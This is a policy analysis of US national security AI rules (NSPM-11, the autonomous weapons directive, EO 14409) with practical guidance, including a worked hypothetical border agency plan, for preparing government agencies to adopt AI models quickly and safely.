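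The directive also fits language models badly. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has detailed procedures for missiles and drones but no specific testing protocols for AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, parts of Maven might need senior review even though Maven doesn't fire weapons. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors an update over a complete rewrite, but agrees that people use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things.

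Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed NSPM-11 because he feared that a rapid update would reduce testing or weaken human judgment over the use of force. According to his office, his questions included how the new directive would prevent AI systems from firing on American troops, and whether the Pentagon had considered that an adversary might provoke an accident with an autonomous weapon to turn a host country against American bases. His worry is reasonable, but a late update is also a problem, because programmes continue in the meantime under rules that the president has ordered the Pentagon to replace.

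Two of those programmes progressed before Trump ordered the update or while it was pending. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish repost of a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April but did not publish. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI, rather than a human as today, starts an action and a human supervises. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

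The other programme is a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's planners want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want, they expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. Many of the command's drones may be remotely piloted, so its creation doesn't show that AI has gained authority to act. But the command's purpose is to field unmanned weapons quickly, and it now has a firm timetable. The public has not yet seen a revised version of the main rule on how much autonomy those weapons may have.

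### Up to 30 days' notice of a new model

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA decides when a model is advanced enough to be a "covered frontier model" (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Developers can then volunteer the model for government review, so that they can fix any flaws before public release. The government may get access up to 30 days before a developer's other partners, and its assessment of the model's cyber abilities is classified. The order also calls for a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can find and fix software flaws together.

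A planner could get at most thirty days' warning from this, and could easily get none. A developer may decline to hand over the model, or may hand it over later. A Chinese company that plans to publish its model's weights has little reason to show them to the NSA first. The warning also reaches the NSA before anyone else, so a police agency or a power-grid regulator will learn of it only if someone passes on a finding from a classified assessment. The NSA has no obligation to warn every office that might soon want the model.

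What an office can do in a month depends on what it has already prepared. If it has access to the model, it can rerun a finished set of test scenarios, but a month is far too short to build secure hosting or negotiate a first contract. The month is probably most useful for cyber defence. An agency that takes three weeks to install updates could complete one round before the model reaches other users, if someone tells it which flaws to fix.

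The order also provides notice of what a model can do, rather than notice that staff are about to use it. Mythos Preview would have triggered such a notice because of its ability to find flaws. GenAI.mil brought AI to more than a million people but would not have triggered one, because its first models were already on sale.

### The rules that NSPM-11 replaced

President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) came with a framework for using AI in national security systems. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, the framework prohibited some uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 has no equivalent and gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights in practice.

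EPIC is right about the memorandum itself, but Trump also ordered a separate governance policy that could restore some of the detail. That policy should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". The memorandum's example of those rules is OMB's M-25-21, which sets the civilian requirements for high-impact AI. If the new policy copied these requirements, an intelligence agency would have to test a high-impact system before using it. However, the phrase "to the extent appropriate" allows the policy to copy very little.

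Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June, but the replacement policy wasn't due until 3 September. Agencies could therefore be without a government-wide framework for up to 90 days, or longer if the policy came late. Individual agencies presumably kept their own rules, since they have to revise them only after the new guidance appears.

EPIC also objects to a phrase in NSPM-11 about the privacy and civil liberties "of American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to many non-citizens in the United States. A presidential memorandum can't remove those protections, and another sentence in NSPM-11 refers to the Constitution without limiting it to citizens. But a border agency analyst who reads the phrase as an instruction could apply the wrong standard when reviewing non-citizens' files.

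### Access can arrive before the tests

Supporters of NSPM-11 think agencies can move quickly and still keep safeguards. The White House argued that demand for AI was surging and that dependence on single suppliers had left troops exposed. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues more carefully in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the government can't build frontier models itself, so it needs contracts, several suppliers and its own means of testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also welcomed the memorandum, and Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, highlights its updated military policies and plans to recruit technical talent.

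The schedule makes it hard to have both quick access to new models and standard testing. Revised buying procedures had to be in place by 3 October, but the testing methods only had to go to the White House for review by then. If a developer released a model on 4 October and the Pentagon met Hegseth's 30-day target, staff would have the model by 3 November, when the White House might still be reviewing the draft methods. NSPM-11 requires rigorous testing in general terms, but its public text doesn't tell agencies to hold back a model until the standard methods exist. Much of the access came before the memorandum. GenAI.mil opened six months before it, and the Pentagon announced its eight agreements for classified networks a month before it.

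Some testing still happens in the meantime. The Pentagon reported months of security testing before ChatGPT arrived, and offices can use their own methods. But results from different offices may not be comparable, and a hurried office can choose an easy test.

GAO auditors found uneven practice in the Pentagon AI projects they examined. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's survey of officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Six had identified risks in using the systems in operations, which counts in their favor because such checks are meant to find risks. Some of the projects were at an early stage,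 and ten is a small sample. The department's Responsible AI Working Council, where offices could have compared their practices, didn't meet from the end of 2024 until August 2025, according to UA.News's *GAO: Pentagon filled 3 of 10 AI oversight positions*, which relays a Defense News report.

With AI-assisted programming, the Pentagon has shown that it can give developers a tool early and still require them to check each result before anyone relies on it. Its September guidance treats code from an AI model as unverified. Developers must review the code for security flaws and subtle bugs before adding it to a project, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to any function that is critical to security or safety. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams must also record which models and versions they used. An equivalent rule for analysts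 would be harder to write, because they can't test an intelligence assessment by running it, as developers can with code.

Readers disagree about whether NSPM-11 is cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive move from governance first to speed first, while Klare sees a new restraint. They are comparing it with different policies. NSPM-11 has fewer concrete limits than Biden's framework, but it covers testing and control more fully than Trump's 2025 orders, which set out to remove regulation. The sequence of deadlines, which favours access, is a better guide for planners than either description.

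Nguyen's main criticism concerns who may set the limits on military AI: the company, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress. NSPM-11 settles who controls a system after delivery, but not who sets these limits. He wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law, including the revised weapons rules when they appear. A Senate panel has approved some rules of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Legislation would also help planners, because a president can replace a memorandum in a day, as Trump did with NSM-25.

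### Testing and weapons rules in Britain

Britain's AISI, which is separate from the armed forces and spy agencies, tests advanced models and publishes many of its results. When it reported in December that new OpenAI models could break into a hardened network, any organisation could read the findings and review its defences. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA makes the main assessment, which is secret, and reportedly also uses such models. The difference is one of degree, however, because the American testing centre at NIST publishes assessments too, some of them jointly with AISI. Secrecy can also be useful, since a detailed public account of a model's attack capabilities could help attackers. But a planner in an ordinary British ministry can learn more from AISI's reports than an American counterpart without clearance can from a classified assessment.

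The two governments are closer on autonomous weapons. At talks in Geneva in November 2026, the United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding agreement, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that draws on press reports. It cites the Guardian as listing Britain among the other countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but decisions needed everyone's consent. The delegates settled on two more years of drafting, and the result may not be binding. National policies such as Directive 3000.09 will therefore be the main written limits specific to these weapons until at least 2028.

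## How a planner can prepare before adoption accelerates

The American orders mostly tell agencies to write policies and revise procedures. An agency that has to introduce a model in a hurry also needs people who can test it, and finding them takes longer than writing a policy. Several research organisations have proposed ways to prepare. Except for Vaintrob's, these proposals were mostly meant for AI emergencies, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a powerful model, rather than a rush by government staff to adopt AI. Much of the preparation is the same, because both situations require expertise at short notice.

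### Finding experts at short notice

Vaintrob proposes standby teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow on short notice. She suggests using the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from bodies such as universities and state governments.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* points out that the act excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier model developers that employ many of the people an agency would want. An agency can instead appoint someone as an expert or consultant, but that person may not do work that regular employees already do. A third route, Schedule A, allows a wider range of work but doesn't let the government and the expert's employer share the salary. None of the three routes requires an open competition for the job, but hiring still typically takes three to six months.

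A Secret security clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, partly because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, colleagues and neighbours. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict people who hold them so tightly that they can do little useful work. Non-citizens, who make up a large share of AI researchers in the United States, can't get a clearance. Many company researchers own shares in their employer, which creates a conflict of interest, and most won't sell them for a few weeks of public service.

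The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy therefore recommends doing the slow steps in advance. An agency would hire experts and get them security clearances, and they would stay in their normal jobs on "zero-hour" status until the agency called them. The reserve of experts in NSPM-11 could work this way. An agency can also set up a framework contract with several suppliers in advance. That takes several months or more, but placing an order under an existing contract takes weeks, or at most a month or two.

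The main weakness of a reserve of outside experts is that everyone may need them at once. A company whose own systems are under attack will be reluctant to lend its security staff. Contractors can advise an agency, but the agency needs employees who understand the subject well enough to question the advice. A contractor's employee who has had no access to classified information for more than 24 months also needs a new clearance. A reserve can therefore add to a small in-house team but can't replace it. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE are probably the best place to start because they already have cleared staff and government contracts, though they can't supply enough people on their own.

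### Getting a warning to someone who can act

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) divide the handling of an emergency into detection, escalation and response. They worry particularly about escalation, because a junior official who receives an alarming report about a model may not know whom to tell, or may tell a superior who lacks the background to see why it matters. They propose a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and a unit that forecasts new capabilities, writes plans and alerts the president's advisers. Each plan would contain triggers, a simple flowchart and contact details for officials and companies.

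An individual agency could use a small version of both. An officer who notices that a model has begun to rank cargo strangely needs a number to call, and the person who answers needs to know who can suspend the model. However, staff who broke a rule themselves are unlikely to call unless the agency promises not to punish them for reporting honestly.

A special unit depends on continued support from senior leaders. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the government needs to be able to track what new models can do, change policy quickly, and contain incidents and learn from them. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought officials and company experts together to investigate major cyber incidents, served the last of these needs. CNAS reports that the board had part-time members and no power to compel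 companies to hand over information, and that it completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

Awareness has a similar weakness because it relies heavily on companies volunteering information. CNAS points out that a developer that reports problems with its own model can make it look riskier than a competitor's model with the same problems. The government should therefore prepare a plan for mandatory reporting in case voluntary reporting fails.

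### Safeguards that survive a crisis

A new federal regulation typically takes two to three years to go from proposal to implementation. CNAS therefore wants officials to write policy playbooks in advance, listing which existing powers they could use against a given risk and whose approval they would need. A playbook can only speed up the use of powers that already exist. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, used such a power in 2024 when it ordered civilian agencies to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product within two days. It could act that fast because Congress had already authorised such orders.

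Vaintrob worries that agencies will drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when they need them most. She adds that clumsy safeguards can increase the risk by making a system look safe when nobody has solved the underlying problem. She wants safeguards that are easy to apply, still make sense when the technology changes, and run automatically where possible. For example, an agency under time pressure is much more likely to keep a log that software writes automatically than a 40-page form that staff must fill in.

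The easiest safeguards aren't always the most important, though. A log records that a model matched the wrong traveller to a watch list, but it doesn't stop an officer from detaining her. Testing the model on old cases could have revealed the problem, but takes much more work than logging. Vaintrob proposes doing this work beforehand, by preparing standard protocols and testing systems that an agency can deploy quickly. These will save less time if each agency has to adapt them to unusual records or equipment.

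Rehearsals can show whether people know their roles. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. A smaller office can start with the 60-minute role-play in the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies. In one of the guidebook's fictional cases, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that officials are using to judge whether a politically explosive video is fake. An hour of this can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to switch the tool off, though not whether the backup system works.

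### Losing a supplier

Suppliers sometimes disappear quickly. Los Angeles schools introduced a chatbot called Ed in March 2024. By July its developer had furloughed most of its staff and the chatbot was off, according to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows that an agency can survive losing a supplier and still be unprepared for the next loss. It gave its workforce Claude in December 2025, then disabled it in 2026 after President Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government. A federal judge later blocked the ban. David Timm, a government-contracts lawyer, said in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* that HHS had managed to "muddle through", presumably with other models.

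In October, however, HHS said in a notice that only Claude could meet its needs. The agency's $1-a-year deal was about to expire, and it planned to give Anthropic a six-month contract without competition. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, the needs included chat, drafting and summarising, which many models can do. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, took the notice as an admission that HHS depended on Claude. She also asked why it hadn't prepared, since everyone knew when the deal would end. HHS replied that it needed to keep vital services running while it arranged a longer contract. A contract's expiry date belongs among the triggers because planners know it in advance.

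Contract terms can help with a planned departure. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for much of the government, issued an AI clause for immediate use on 1 October. According to Holland & Knight (2026), an early draft included rules on moving data between suppliers and required contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing a service provider. The agency later revised the draft, so a planner should check the final wording. Even if the notice requirement remains, it would not help if a developer paused a faulty model overnight.

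### A plan for an imaginary agency

A hypothetical border security agency has 50,000 staff, of whom 5,000 use an approved chatbot each week. Its figures and thresholds are also invented. Its planners first sort tasks by how much harm a mistake could do and whether staff could undo it.

| Task | Harm from a mistake | Can staff undo it? | Highest permitted level of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting e-mails, summarising public documents | Low | Yes | Regular use |
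| Translating travellers' papers | Moderate | Yes, if a translator checks before a refusal | Regular use |
| Repairing software on office computers | Moderate | Yes, by restoring the old version | Authority to act, on office computers only |
| Ranking cargo for inspection | High | No, once the cargo has left the port | Integration, after testing |
| Matching travellers to a watch list | High | Only partly | Access for a test group |
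| Refusing entry | High | Only partly | None |

Sorting tasks this way can allow a deeper use of AI while ruling out a shallower one, which a simple ranking by level of use would miss. The agency lets an AI agent repair office computers without asking permission, because an engineer can restore the old software in minutes. It doesn't let most officers even consult a model about a watch list.

Cargo ranking needs an extra check, because inspectors who open only the top-ranked containers never find what the model missed. The agency therefore also opens 100 randomly chosen low-ranked containers a day. If it opens 3,000 in a month and finds no contraband, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 low-ranked containers hold any. That result is only mildly reassuring, because with 10,000 containers arriving each day, inspectors could still be missing up to ten a day.

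The planners then list what takes longest and start it first.

| Preparation | Likely time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten testers with Top Secret clearances | 9 to 18 months or more | 3 to 6 months to hire, then 6 to 12 or more to clear |
| Second supplier on secure hosting | 7 to 9 months | New suppliers on GenAI.mil in 2026 |
| 400 test cases from closed files | 4 months | Assumption |
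| Half a day's training for all staff | 10 weeks | 20 trainers, each teaching 50 people a day |

The agency puts testers first, even though nobody outside it will notice them. It can wait to train everyone until a trigger fires, but it trains 2,000 volunteers early so that every office has someone to ask.

Each trigger has one owner, who can act without asking permission, and a deputy who covers nights and holidays. The planners chose early signals, such as blocked visits to chatbots, and signs of trouble after a tool becomes available.

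| Trigger | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 different staff try to reach blocked chatbots in a week | Head of training | Offer training and the approved tool to the offices concerned within two weeks |
| An order or contract to introduce a new model | Head of testing | Start the test cases and call up the analyst panel within three days |
| Weekly users double within four weeks | Operations chief | Find out which tasks are growing and check 200 logged answers |
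| A model gains access to live case files, or acts outside its permitted level | Security chief | Cut the connection the same day |
| A contract has 180 days left, or a supplier announces a withdrawal | Contracts chief | Choose a replacement and set a date for the switch |
| A model contributes to serious harm, or fails its weekly check | Duty officer | Stop that task within an hour and return to manual work |

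The last row is the stop rule. Each week staff check 200 of the model's answers for each task. If people doing the same work make mistakes in 2% of cases, an equally accurate model should make about four mistakes in 200 answers, and the duty officer stops the task if there are more than eight. An equally accurate model will fail this check by chance about once a year. A model that makes twice as many mistakes will fail it in about 40% of weeks, so the agency will probably catch it within three weeks. A larger sample would catch it sooner but take more staff time.

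The logs record the question, the answer, the model version and what the employee did next. Without a record of what the employee did, reviewers could count wrong answers but couldn't tell whether anybody acted on them. The agency keeps the logs on its own machines in a format that doesn't depend on the supplier.

Manual work is the hardest fallback to preserve. The 600 people in the cargo and translation teams spend one day each quarter working without AI, because skills fade and new recruits may never have learned the old method. An agency that cuts these posts once the model works will have a fallback plan but not the staff to carry it out. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture has already called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

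Thirty days after a model becomes available, managers review who uses it, for which tasks, and how many mistakes occur. They can lower a task's permitted level but not raise it. At the 90-day review, they can do either. By then the novelty has worn off, so testers also insert a few known errors into the work to see whether staff still notice them.

### An order to deploy within 30 days

Suppose a minister orders the agency to deploy a new model within 30 days. The agency already uses the model's supplier, and the testers and test cases are ready.

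The head of testing starts on the first day. The testers run each of the 400 cases in four wordings, five times per wording, which gives 8,000 answers. Ten people each score 80 answers a day and finish in ten working days. Meanwhile, 40 analysts work through briefs with planted errors. By about day 16 the agency knows which tasks the model can do, and managers have two weeks left to fix settings and open accounts.

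Training limits how quickly the agency can extend use of the model, because 30 days include only about 21 working days and, at 1,000 people a day, at most 21,000 of the 50,000 staff can attend a session. The agency lets all staff use the model for drafting and gives them a page of instructions, but translators get access only after training. Cargo ranking starts at two ports, where officers continue to use the old method and compare the results. Only the test group uses the model for watch-list matching. The agency can truthfully report that it has deployed the model within 30 days, because the order didn't specify a level of use.

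If the minister rejects that and insists on watch-list matching at every airport, the agency's director can sign an exception that names the test the agency skipped and the official who accepted the risk. The exception expires after 30 days unless the director signs it again. Logs and the stop rule still apply, since neither delays the launch.

The plan can't meet the deadline if the model comes from a new supplier without approved hosting, because approval takes months. In that case, the agency can only offer the closest model it already has. If it hadn't prepared at all, its first cleared testers might not arrive until nine months after the order.

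### A supplier pauses its model

Suppose the main supplier finds a dangerous fault and pauses its model for everyone. The agency moves its translation to the second supplier within hours. It can do so because it already sends a tenth of its translation there every week, so the accounts work and staff know the tool. Twice a year it also moves all translation over for a day to check that the second supplier can handle the volume.

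Cargo is harder to handle without a model because analysts can review only 4,000 of the day's 10,000 containers. The plan already lists 5,000 that usually come from well-known shippers and can pass with only random inspections, which leaves 1,000 containers a day waiting. The testers spend three days running 100 cargo cases on the second supplier's current version, which may have changed since the last rehearsal. If it passes and ranking resumes after five days, 5,000 containers will be waiting. Without the list, there would be 30,000, and the port might well be full.

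When the agent that repairs office computers gets a new model, it loses a level of autonomy. For the first 30 days, the new model only proposes repairs and an engineer approves each one, because the old model's good record is no evidence that the new model will behave the same way.

A second supplier is less independent than it looks if it rents the same cloud as the first or resells the same developer's model. The contracts chief has to check for this before signing. An open-weight model on the agency's own servers would be a useful third option.

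### Objections to planning in advance

A plan meant to make rapid adoption safer could also speed it up. A minister who hears that the agency is "ready" may order a faster deployment than she otherwise would. One reply is that leaders hurry anyway, as the Pentagon did when it opened GenAI.mil to everyone while short of staff for its responsible AI work. A better reply is that some preparations encourage haste much more than others. Secure hosting and open contracts remove obstacles to a quick launch, while test cases and practice in manual work don't, and can give officials evidence for refusing one. An agency worried about this risk should therefore build its tests before it buys extra capacity.

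Plans also go out of date. The United States first published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and didn't substantively revise it for eight years. CNAS reports that officials published a draft update in late 2024 but still hadn't finished it in November 2025. AI changes faster than officials have updated this plan. After an exercise described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, a participant, Peter Huang, said it seemed impossible to write a plan that covers every possible threat.

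A plan doesn't need to anticipate every reason an agency might lose a model, and it probably won't. Whether the cause is a lawsuit, a bankruptcy or a safety fault, the agency's officers will have to rank cargo by hand. The permitted levels in the illustration depend on tasks, which change more slowly than models. Phone numbers, test cases and clearances go out of date, so each needs an owner and a renewal date. Rehearsals will reveal some of what the owners forget.

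The most serious objection is that leaders will waive the plan under pressure. Hegseth gave a team the power to waive the Pentagon's internal rules, and no agency plan can bind a minister determined to ignore it. Requiring written exceptions helps a little, because officials may hesitate to put their name to a skipped test, but exceptions can become routine. CNAS notes that federal agencies have been criticized for overusing a shortcut that lets them issue rules before asking for public comment. A planner can count the exceptions each quarter and treat a rising number as a warning. Only legislation would offer firmer protection, but mistakes in it would take longer to correct.

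### What preparation costs if nothing happens

The imaginary agency's plan takes about 30 staff-years of work in its first year, or 0.06% of its workforce.

| Item | Staff-years |
|---|---|
| Ten testers | 10 |
| Quarterly practice in manual work | 11 |
| Training 2,000 volunteers | 4.5 |
| Analyst panel | 1.5 |
| Staff who maintain the plan | 3 |

At $150,000 each, 30 staff-years cost $4.5 million. If the second supplier and its hosting cost another $5.5 million, the total is $10 million a year. Training the other 48,000 staff in advance would add about 110 staff-years, so the plan delays their training until a trigger is met. A new Top Secret clearance costs the government a little over $5,000, so ten cost about $50,000.

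Whether the plan is worth its cost depends on how likely a rush to adopt AI is and how much harm the plan would prevent. If the chance of a rush is 10% a year, the plan breaks even when it prevents $100 million of harm per rush. At 1% a year, it would have to prevent $1 billion. At a border agency, port closures, wrongful detentions and leaked files could plausibly cause $100 million of harm, but it would take a disaster to cause $1 billion.

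These calculations treat the money as wasted in a quiet year, which is too pessimistic. The agency would also need the test cases for careful, gradual adoption, and officers who can rank cargo by hand are useful in any computer failure. RAND argues more broadly that organisations which adopt AI later but manage its risks better could end up ahead of early adopters. That depends on AI incidents being common and serious enough to hurt the early adopters, and nobody yet knows whether they will be.

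An agency that can't afford the whole plan should start with the testers and the test cases. Both take a long time to prepare, and a good test is useful whether adoption is fast or slow. The second supplier is the most expensive item in the plan and can wait while the agency uses AI only for drafting. It should be in place before anyone makes a model part of cargo ranking, because after that a paused model can stop the port.
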